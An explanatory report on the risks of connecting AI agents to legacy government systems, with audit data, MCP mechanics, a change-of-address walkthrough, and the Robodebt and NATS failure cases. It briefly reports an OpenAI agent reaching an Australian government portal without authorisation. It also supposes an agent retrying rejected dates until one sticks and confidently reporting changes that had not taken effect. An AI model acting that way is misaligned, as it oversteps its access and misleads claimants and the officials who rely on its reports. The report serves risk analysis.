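# Risks of connecting autonomous AI agents to fragile legacy public infrastructure

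## Old public systems and the AI agents being attached to them

Governments keep tax accounts, pay benefits, store health records and direct air traffic with computer systems that are often decades old. Most of this software still works, but it is hard to change, few people understand it well, and in some cases the supplier no longer fixes it. In the past few years, software companies have built AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out through other software. Some governments have begun to connect agents to their own systems, and agents run by other people have begun to reach public systems over the internet. The risks depend on both the agent and the system it reaches.

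A legacy system is an old system still in use that is hard to change, staff or patch (install fixes for known faults or security holes), or that its supplier no longer supports. Official bodies define "legacy system" differently, which limits comparisons between their figures.

### COBOL, mainframes and batch runs

A typical old government system is a COBOL program on a mainframe. COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language from the 1950s for business records. It suits programs that process large files and do exact arithmetic on sums of money. A mainframe is a large central computer that can handle a great many transactions with little interruption. Both are still sold. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *COBOL still runs critical business systems* that IBM released a new COBOL product for its mainframes in September 2026. He says the language survives because decades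 of business rules and links to other data surround the code, and an agency that replaced the language would still have to replace those too.

Many of these systems collect the day's transactions and process them together, often overnight, in what programmers call a batch run. At the end, the run produces payments, letters and files for other systems. This method suits work such as paying several million pensions on one date. But accounts are not updated until the run, so a clerk looking at one in the afternoon may see it as it stood the night before. A wrong entry can also go unnoticed for hours and then take effect along with thousands of correct ones.

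The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps business taxpayers' accounts in a system of this kind, the Business Master File. *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, an analysis by the National Taxpayers Union, a taxpayers' advocacy group, dates the system to 1965 and puts its operating cost at $332 million a year. The main system for individual taxpayers, which helps the IRS assess taxes and generate refunds, dates from the late 1960s, according to *Outdated and Old IT Systems Slow Government and Put Taxpayers at Risk* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO adds that fewer and fewer programmers know COBOL.

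Agencies are short of programmers, and when staff retire they can also lose the knowledge of why a system works as it does. A benefits program in COBOL may contain forty years of amendments to the law, plus exceptions added because of a court ruling or a fault in another system. A competent programmer can find an exception in the code, but only the person who added it may know the reason for it. Once that person retires, nobody can say with confidence whether it is safe to remove. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in the GAO podcast interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that the staff who know how to maintain these systems have often retired or left government. Some manufacturers have also gone out of business, so agencies cannot buy spare parts.

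Such losses can be sudden. The National Taxpayers Union, for example, put recent departures at 23% of the IRS's IT workforce. Losses can also lead to further losses. The Auditor-General of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) describes how ageing technology makes skilled staff harder to attract and keep, which increases reliance on contractors and the risk of losing knowledge. In the UK public sector, contractors, consultants and managed services accounted for 55% of the £26 billion technology budget in 2023, and permanent staff for less than 20%, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). The review adds that temporary staffing makes it harder to retain institutional knowledge.

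AI has started to ease the shortage of people who can read the old languages. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models handle COBOL and Fortran substantially better than their predecessors on the company's own coding benchmarks. Smith considers translation only half the job and judges success by whether the new program preserves the old one's business logic, arithmetic precision and behaviour in daily use. Even a model that handles COBOL well has no access to the reasons behind the old code if nobody wrote them down.

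### How much of government runs on legacy systems

The most detailed public list of legacy systems comes from the United States. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) covers 69 systems, which 24 large federal agencies named when asked for the three they each most needed to modernise. The auditors scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and operating cost, and identified the 11 with the highest scores. They withheld the systems' names for security reasons.

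| Department or agency | Age in years | Hardware and software supported | Legacy language in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Treasury (System 9) | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Treasury (System 10) | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Transportation | 31 | No | Yes |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | No |
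| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Interior | 23 | No | Yes |

Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages, and four have unsupported hardware or software. Seven run with known security vulnerabilities. GAO found vulnerabilities at the Environmental Protection Agency that the agency cannot fix without modernising the system. Walsh said in the GAO interview that eight of the 11 cannot adopt "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks a user's identity each time they try to reach another part of it, not only when they first log in. On an older network, a person or program that has got in faces few further checks.

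A system's age is a poor guide to what is wrong with it. The three oldest on the list, at 55 to 60 years, all use legacy languages but have supported hardware and software. Three of the four unsupported systems are 31 years old or younger. For agencies that depend on legacy languages, retired programmers are harder to replace than hardware. GAO stresses the dwindling number of people with the skills to maintain the Treasury's two tax systems, which run on COBOL and assembly language (a notation close to the machine's own instructions).

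The list is a selection of bad cases from a longer list that the agencies drew up, so it cannot be used to calculate a percentage for the federal government as a whole. GAO considers it likely that more systems need attention. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. The government spends more than $100 billion each year on IT and cyber-related investments, and agencies have typically reported that about 80% of this goes to operating and maintaining existing IT.

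The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that legacy technology made up 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. This is a rough figure, averaged from survey answers that ranged from 10% to 60% between organisations. About 15% of respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate, and there is no full register to check the other answers against. The government's *Understanding our digital systems*, part of a plan for digital reform, promises a new approach in autumn 2026 for gathering more complete data.

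*The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), an annual report to Parliament from Australia's national cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, found that 59% of government entities said legacy technology had impaired their ability to implement the Essential Eight. These are the directorate's basic protections, including prompt patching, limits on administrators' privileges, multi-factor login and regular backups. The survey reached 94% of entities, so its coverage was high. But the 59% doesn't show how much each entity relies on old technology, since a department with one troublesome old server counts the same as one that runs almost entirely on old systems.

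The trend in the Australian figure is also hard to interpret. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* reports that it rose from 52% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate made the Essential Eight more demanding in November 2023, between those two surveys, so some of the increase may come from stricter requirements that old systems could not meet, with no change in the systems.

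The three governments do not mean the same thing by "legacy" either:

- GAO uses the loosest wording. In GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023), legacy systems are simply those that are "outdated or obsolete". The IRS has a rule of thumb for "outdated": 25 years or older, or in a programming language that is no longer used.
- Australia applies a two-part test, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Managing the risks of legacy IT* sets out. The product must be at the end of its life or out of support, and it must also meet a further condition, such as being impractical to update, no longer cost-effective or above the acceptable level of risk.
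- The UK's 28% rests on a definition with five alternatives: an end-of-life product, no supplier support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective, or above the acceptable risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered this narrower than the usage of most private companies, which would put the share higher.

The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (August 2026) has since changed the test. A system is now legacy if its continued use creates a "persistent, unacceptable burden or risk" and nobody can support or secure it effectively or economically any longer. Meeting any one of seven criteria is enough. The criteria deliberately leave out age, and they include expired contracts, unsuitable hardware, reliance on another legacy system, and a lack of people with the skills to maintain the system.

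Whether a system counts as legacy can depend on the definition. A 59-year-old tax system that runs on supported hardware and is still maintained by an in-house team might not count under the Australian definition, because it is neither at the end of its life nor out of support. Under the new British definition, it would count as soon as too few people understood it. The Australian Signals Directorate does warn that technology supported by internal staff may become legacy when the people with the necessary skills leave. Because the definitions differ, the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries. They do support the conclusion that old systems are common in all three governments and, by the agencies' own account, weaken security.

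### What an AI agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a web form or a payment request. The language model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop continues until the task is done or something stops it.

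Pension Credit, a British top-up for pensioners on low incomes, has an online application, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that caseworkers must retype the information into several separate legacy systems. Suppose a recipient writes to the office to say that they have started receiving a private pension of £20 a month.

A fixed script, a program whose steps a programmer has set in advance, could update the record if the £20 were entered in the right box of an electronic form, but it can't interpret a letter in the pensioner's own words. A chatbot can interpret the letter and draft an answer about how income affects the award, but a caseworker still has to change the record. An agent reads the letter, looks up the pensioner's record, changes the income field and sends a reply. The last three steps are tool calls, and changing the income field alters what the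 government treats as the pensioner's income.

Suppose the model misreads £20 a month as £20 a week. A chatbot would produce a misleading draft, but an agent would enter the wrong figure in the record and send a confident, well-written reply confirming the change. The next batch run would then calculate a payment from that figure. Twenty pounds a month is about £4.60 a week, so if the award falls pound for pound with income, the pensioner would lose roughly £15 a week too much.

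Public administration has long experience with older kinds of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) classes the benefits eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded systems, whose failures typically came from incorrectly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. Such a fault recurs in every similar case, which is bad for claimants but gives auditors a rule to find. The paper's example of a general-purpose chatbot is New York City's MyCity, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. MyCity could cause harm only through people who believed its answers.

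Rystrøm and colleagues argue that checking whether an answer was right is no longer enough when an agency uses agents. The agency must watch the process as it runs and interrupt it if necessary. They also point out that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. An agency that connects one today can find plenty of evidence that agents write software well, but very little on how often they would misread a pensioner's letter.

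### The agency's own agent and the agent from outside

An agency that connects its own agent chooses the model, the tools and the login, decides what to record, and can switch the agent off. There are still few public examples. Rystrøm and colleagues describe Estonia's Bürokratt, an originally hand-coded chatbot that the government is upgrading so that a language model can query public databases to answer citizens' questions. In Canada, the government of Alberta has used agents to examine its own software, as Friesen (2026) reported in *What Alberta found when it pointed 50 agents at its own code*. An agent that examines code poses very different risks from one that edits benefit records, even within the same government.

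Old systems also hinder AI projects. The COBOL systems at the British tax authority, HMRC, need additional software before they can share data with modern programs, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* lists fragmented technology, poor data quality and complex layers of software as barriers to wider use of AI in the British government.

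In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the main official advice on such connections, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies group the risks by source: an agent's privileges, its design and configuration, its behaviour, the structure of connected agents and tools, and the difficulty of assigning accountability. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out the Pension Credit agent, because a person's income record is sensitive however small the change to it.

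Agents run by people outside the agency may also access its systems. Some of this access is legitimate, as when a citizen's AI assistant fills in a claim form. Rystrøm and colleagues expect agents to reduce the effort of dealing with government, but warn that a surge of automated requests could exceed what offices can process. Other access is unauthorised. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026) discusses an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that held Medicare statistics. The agency that owns a system controls what the system exposes to the internet and what it accepts, but not an outside agent's model, instructions or tools.

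The agency's own agent, which has a valid login, is therefore more likely to run into trouble with unwritten rules and overnight processing, while an outside agent may find an unpatched fault or a forgotten web page. In the Information Age article, the researcher Abu Barkat Ullah writes that AI may change how quickly and persistently an agent finds and acts on vulnerabilities in ageing systems, but does not create them. For decades an obscure weakness in a little-used portal was fairly unlikely to be found because looking for it was not worth a person's time, but an agent can do the search much more cheaply.

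## How an agent reaches an old system

An agency can connect an agent to an old system in four main ways. The agent can operate the screens that clerks use. It can call an interface layer, software between the agent and the old system that translates and restricts requests. It can query the database directly, or it can put a file in the queue for the next batch run. Each route has different checks and returns a different kind of answer, so the same request can have different results depending on the route.

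### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting a language model to tools. The agency puts a program called an MCP server in front of its system. The server publishes a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. A pension office might offer one tool that finds a person's record and another that changes an address, given the account number, the new address and a start date.

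A second program, the client, runs alongside the model and fetches the server's list of tools. It passes the list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends this call to the server, which carries it out on the old system and returns a result marked to show whether there was an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides when to use them, based on the context and the user's request. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit how often a client can call a tool.

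The standard specifies the form of the request, and the agency decides how to carry it out. A tool named "change address" can use any of the four routes, and the model has only the tool's name and description to indicate which one. A tool can also be very broad. One example in the specification runs any database query the model writes.

The specification recommends that clients pass errors such as an out-of-range date back to the model, so that it can correct the input and retry. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but in a benefits system a refusal may mean that something is wrong with the case. If the old system rejects a pensioner's change of address because the start date falls before her claim began, a clerk would probably telephone her. A model that treats the refusal as a formatting problem may try other dates until the system accepts one, leaving a date in the record that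 nobody gave.

Developers have taken up MCP quickly. The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Developers and automated systems download the same kit many times, so the figure does not show how many organisations use MCP or how many of those are public agencies.

### One change of address by four routes

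Suppose a pensioner writes to say that she has moved to 3 Station Road, and an agent has to update her record.

| Route | What the agent sends | What comes back | Checks that still run | Checks it bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's screens | Keystrokes | The next screen, with any message | Those in the screens and the programs behind them | The clerk's own judgement |
| Interface layer | A named request with fixed inputs | A result, an error or a reference number | Those in the old programs that the layer calls | Screen checks that the layer does not repeat |
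| Direct database access | A query or an update command | Records, or a count of records changed | Rules stored in the database itself | Those in the screens and programs |
| Batch file | Records in a set layout | Confirmation of receipt, with results after the run | Those in the batch program | On-screen warnings and questions |

An agent can operate an old system through its screens without any change to the system, which appeals to an agency whose staff are afraid to touch the code. The agent's software opens the same terminal program that a clerk uses, reads the screen and sends keystrokes. Fixed scripts have worked this way for years, but agents that can navigate an unfamiliar screen are newer. The major model suppliers began to offer them in autumn 2024, according to Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*.

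When the agent types the address and presses Enter, the old system runs the same checks it would run on a clerk's entry. It can reject an impossible postcode, for example, or a login without permission to edit the record. But the agent lacks an experienced clerk's knowledge, and may not know that a certain code in the corner of the screen means a colleague is investigating the case and nobody should touch it. The agent can also type into the wrong record if a page loads slowly and the previous person's record is still on the screen.

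With an interface layer, the agent sends the account number, address and start date as separate inputs and gets back a structured answer. Which checks run depends on how the agency built the layer. If the layer passes the request to the program behind the clerk's screen, most of the old checks still apply. If it writes directly to the database, only the checks its builders copied into it will run. The layer can also be stricter than the old system, for example by allowing changes to only one account at a time and refusing any request to change bank details. HMRC's COBOL systems already need additional software to share data with modern programs, so an agency in that position may have part of a layer to build on.

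Direct database access bypasses the old programs. The agent sends a command to set the address on the pensioner's account to 3 Station Road, and the database confirms that it has changed one record. The database applies some rules itself, such as a maximum length for the address, but in many old systems most of the rules are in the programs. When a clerk enters an address on a screen and presses Enter, for example, code in the program checks the postcode. A command sent directly to the database doesn't run that code, and the database has no copy of the check, so an impossible postcode is saved to the record.

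Besides checking the new address a clerk enters, the screen program might save the old one in a history file, transfer the case to the office for the new district and send a letter to confirm the move. The direct update does none of this, so the pensioner's address is correct but her case is still with the wrong office. An agent with read-only access avoids this problem, though it can still misread what a field means, and a large query can slow the system for the clerks.

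A batch file suits a system that updates its accounts overnight. The agent writes a record with the account number, address and start date in fixed positions, and puts the file in the queue. The system may reply "accepted" within a second, but this means only that the file has arrived. At two in the morning the batch program reads the record and rejects it because one digit of the account number is wrong. The rejection goes on a list for a clerk to handle the next day. By then the agent may have told a pensioner that her address has changed.

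An interface layer in front of a batch system can mislead in the same way. A web server can return status code 202, "Accepted", to show that it has received a request but not finished processing it, and it may still reject the request later. MCP has an extension for slow work, called Tasks, which lets the client check back for the outcome. This helps only if the agency builds a connection that returns the result of the overnight run to the MCP server. Until the result arrives, the agent should tell the pensioner only that the office has received her request.

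### Timeouts and duplicate requests

A program that sends a request times out if it gets no answer within a set period, perhaps 30 seconds. Old systems can be slow at busy times, so an agent's requests will time out regularly. When this happens, the agent cannot distinguish between a request that was lost on the way, one that is still waiting, and one that the old system carried out but whose answer was lost. If the agent sends the request again, the old system may make the same change twice.

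An agent using the clerk's screens might lose its connection just after it submits a change of address. It logs in again and checks the record. If the system updates records immediately, the agent sees the new address and can stop. If the system updates them overnight, the agent still sees the old address and has good reason to enter the new one again. Repeating a call through an interface layer can create a second transaction. An agent that submits batch files may queue a second file behind the first, and the overnight run then processes both.

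A direct database update is the least troublesome of the four when a request is repeated, because setting an address to 3 Station Road twice leaves it at 3 Station Road. Programmers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that a repeat has no further effect. Paying someone £20 is not idempotent, and a change of address may not be either if it goes through the old programs. Suppose the system stores a current and a previous address, and copies the current one into the "previous" field at each change. The first request moves the old address there. The second overwrites it with 3 Station Road, erasing the record of where the pensioner used to live. Two changes in one day might also trigger a fraud check that delays her pension.

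An agent that retries every timed-out request will accumulate duplicates even if timeouts are rare. If it makes 10,000 address changes a month, 1% of them time out, and half of those had actually gone through, it will submit 50 duplicates a month, which is too few to stand out in the monthly totals.

The usual remedy is a unique request number. The software around the model creates a number for the pensioner's address change before the first attempt and sends the same number with every retry. When the receiving system gets a new number, it makes the change and stores the number with the result. When it gets a number it has already stored, it returns the stored result and leaves the record alone. However many times the agent retries, the pensioner's address changes only once.

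Several details decide whether this works:

- The number must belong to the change and not to the attempt. If the model makes up a new number for each retry, every retry looks like a new request.
- The system must save the number and the change together, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other.
- It must keep numbers for longer than the longest possible delay. A file that misses Friday's run may wait until Monday.
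- If a known number arrives with a different address, the system should refuse it, because the sender has made a mistake.

MCP does not supply such a number. It numbers each message only so that the client can match answers to requests. When a client resends a call because the server requested more information, the specification requires a new message number. Since the July 2026 version, there has also been no session to link each request to the one before. The agency therefore has to make the request number one of the tool's own inputs.

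MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, meaning it is safe to retry after a failure. According to a March 2026 post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients should assume that a tool without this label is unsafe to repeat, but many servers omit such labels and clients differ in how strictly they follow this default. The label also only describes the tool's behavior, so a tool wrongly labeled as idempotent will still create duplicates when retried.

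An old system may have nowhere to store a request number. The interface layer can keep the list instead, which protects against repeated calls from the agent. But the layer can itself time out while waiting for the old system, leaving it unclear whether the old system made the change. The layer then has to check the old system's records or the results of the overnight run before it resends the request. A clerk's screen usually has no box for a request number either, so an agent that works through the screens needs a rule to stop after a timeout and leave the case to a person, unless it can confirm what happened.

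### Processes that are partly on paper

A change of address may take several routes. One office might enter it on a screen and send it to a second in a nightly file, while a third waits for a printed form. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials about how their agencies oversee digital projects. They argue that the full benefits of agents depend on services being digital from end to end, which is unlikely in public bodies with "fragmented, often partially manual, processes across legacy systems". They advise agencies not to assume that software can observe the whole process, and to have people take over where automated oversight falls short. An agent may correctly report that it has changed the pensioner's address even though the third office is still writing to the old one.

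According to the interviews, project teams generally went to the data protection or security unit for approval at set moments, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or the addition of a feature. Oversight after approval was not generally continuous. An MCP server's list of tools can change at any time, so an agent approved to look up addresses could later gain a tool that changes them. In these agencies a new tool ought to count as a new feature, but someone on the project has to notice and report it.

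Schmitz and colleagues conducted only six interviews, covering three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They recruited everyone through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so the officials probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. The researchers do not say how many of the six agencies have partly manual processes, and they warn against applying the results directly to other countries. Their paper is useful for identifying kinds of problems, but it can't show how common those problems are.

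### What governments have connected so far

The agents that governments have announced mostly read records, answer questions or produce documents. Public accounts of the best-known projects, in Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, do not describe an agent that changes records in a decades-old system.

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting an agent complete a service. Diia.AI is an assistant in Diia, the government's services portal and app. *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that the assistant began with income certificates. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) reports that it came to the mobile app in May 2026 and added residency certificates for adults and children. The assistant also notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a link to pay. It runs on Google's Gemini model and is still in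 open beta, a public test version. The ministry says personal data stays within Diia's secured perimeter and does not enter the public Gemini model.

Diia.AI needs a person's income or residence details to issue a certificate, but the announcement does not list the registers it can read or state whether it can write to any of them. None of the listed services requires it to edit an existing record. Diia itself dates only from 2020, so Diia.AI's success would be weak evidence that an agent could be successfully connected to a mainframe.

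The IRS began introducing Agentforce, an agent product from the software company Salesforce, in November 2025. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate and the Office of Appeals would use it to search and summarise cases. The agents must read case files to summarise them, but the report does not say which systems they can search. A Salesforce executive told Axios that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money, which leaves open whether they can edit case records.

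The Treasury's public list of AI projects offers little more. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found two agentic tools for the IRS on the list, neither yet in use. One would check the code that sets up the agency's cloud systems, and the other would decide where to send scanned mail from taxpayers. The mail tool could affect the old tax systems, since a misrouted letter might never reach the right account. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, 65 of which the agency had marked as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. The auditors also found that even the internal list omitted some tools for building criminal cases. An agent's absence from the public list is therefore weak evidence that the IRS does not have it.

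In the UK, GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot, not an agent. It answers from guidance published on GOV.UK and has no access to personal information, so it cannot read or change anyone's record. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over two pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Many of the answers marked inaccurate covered only part of the question. The accuracy figure measures how well the chatbot explains the rules, not how often an agent would change a record correctly.

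The British government also plans agents that act for people. Its August 2025 announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, described agents that would fill in forms and book appointments, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. One example is an agent that updates the address on a digital driving licence when someone moves. The first project is an assistant for job seekers, built with Anthropic. A second government announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, said in January 2026 that using the assistant would be optional and that a pilot should begin later that year. Neither announcement specifies which records the agents could read or change, or how a new address would reach the driving licence system.

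## Undocumented rules and misread data

An old system can run all its checks on a request, carry it out exactly and still end up with a wrong record. The checks test the form of an entry, such as whether a date exists or an amount is a number, but cannot test whether the person or program that made the entry understood what the field meant.

Suppose a pension office's database has a field for private pension income, and one record shows 20.00. The figure is weekly for claims opened since 1998 but monthly for older claims, because the office copied those figures from an earlier system without converting them. Staff who handle the older claims know this, and the payment program allows for it, but the database contains no note about it. An agent that reads the field directly could mistake a monthly figure for a weekly one. It would then overstate the claimant's income and reduce the award by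 too much, and no check would fail because the number itself is valid.

Exceptions can also be undocumented. A benefits office may ignore a certain kind of war pension when it adds up income, and that rule may exist only in the payment program. The order of steps can matter too. A clerk may have to close an old award before opening a new one, because otherwise the overnight run pays both.

Official investigations in Australia, the United Kingdom and Michigan have traced failures of this kind in detail. All three systems followed fixed rules, and none involved an AI agent. The investigations are good evidence of what happens when software misreads valid data and acts on it, but they cannot show how often an agent would make such a mistake.

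### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over every fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax data to claim back welfare payments under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview, including its account of how the debts were calculated.

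The welfare department recorded the income each recipient declared for each fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, which gave an amount and a period of employment that could be as broad as the financial year. When the two records disagreed, the department's system prompted the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the employer's amount evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit from these averages. But the Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

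Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit reduction per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
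| Debt over 13 benefit fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, yet the system calculates a debt of A$5,525. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,077.50. The employer's total, the number of fortnights and the division are all correct, but the system wrongly treats the year's income as if it had been earned evenly across the fortnights.

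Averaging does little harm to someone with the same pay all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, notes that many people on benefits have unstable earnings. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The method was therefore least accurate for people moving in and out of work, who also tend to need benefits.

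Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures only started an inquiry. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment information. This was how they learned when the person had earned the money, which the tax data did not show. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes for pay they had received five years earlier.

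The online system also misread people's answers. Some recipients confirmed the employer's name and the annual amount because they were true. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread the amount over the whole period. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had used the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The last part of a limited release covered about 1,000 recipients, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In that June 2026 judgment, the Federal Court approved a new settlement that provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier one. Services Australia's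 *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

An agent with access to both sets of records could make the same substitution. Both contain something called income, and if a tool requires a fortnightly amount and the agent has only an annual one, dividing the annual figure is the obvious way to fill the gap. An agent could also repeat the confirmation error by asking a claimant whether a figure is correct without explaining how it will use the answer.

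The comparison fails because officials had already been told about the rule, so better software would not have corrected them. The rule was in the Act, and government lawyers pointed out in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the calculation of payments would not change. Beach adds that the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

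Some of the scheme's smaller faults are closer to what an agent would face every day. The system sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name, so it counted the same earnings twice. An agent might well recognise that a company's registered name and its trading name belong to one employer. But it might also mistake two employers with similar names for one and undercount the person's earnings.

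### Two waypoints with the same code

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls air traffic in British airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how it happened.

1. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross UK airspace. The plan complied fully with international rules.
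2. Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to a European format and added extra waypoints, which are named points along a route.
3. The NATS software looked for the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point. It rejected the first two candidates for the exit, correctly, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
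4. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.
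6. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too.

Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 800. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and to 30 an hour by 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. According to About Manchester's report on the panel's interim findings, 300,000 people had flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, according to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage*. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

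The design document that NATS gave the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, required the software to handle duplicate waypoints. The industry knew that waypoints shared names, since more than 3,000 of them do worldwide. But the coding proved more complex than the manufacturer expected, and the programmers left out the necessary logic. The system then processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering the combination of conditions that exposed the omission. That long record of success was poor evidence about a rare case, and a trial of an agent on a few thousand pension records would be even weaker evidence about rare cases there.

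NATS engineers knew each system well, but they had no clear documentation of how the systems connected. The system that delivered messages removed a message from its queue only after the receiving system had processed it, so the flight plan stayed at the front. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the queue sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown. Their most expert engineer did not recognise the fault message, and they called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

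The review describes this as a legacy system, although it entered service only in 2018. NATS's investigation had concluded that constant changes made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of all its systems. NATS treated this as a minor finding, but the panel considered it a major one. Without such a map, an organisation would find it hard to tell an agent what depends on the record it is about to change.

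A language model would probably rule out North Dakota as the place where a flight to Paris leaves British airspace. An agent could have chosen Deauville and continued processing flight plans, and its guess would have been correct. But it might also guess when a plan really is corrupt, giving controllers a believable route that the aircraft was not going to fly. The NATS software handled the contradiction badly, but it raised an alarm within seconds and produced no false data.

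The panel thought the system should have been able to set the one bad plan aside and continue with the rest, instead of guessing or shutting down. The manufacturer had not allowed this because later messages amend earlier ones, and the amendments may be corrupted if the first message is missing. A pension office has the same problem. If an agent sets aside an unclear letter about a new private pension, it should not process the next letter, which reports that the pension has doubled. It has to be told to hold back everything that arrives later about the same person.

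The backup protected against broken hardware, but it ran the same software and so repeated the same mistake. An agency that uses a second copy of a model to check the first may likewise get the same misreading twice.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

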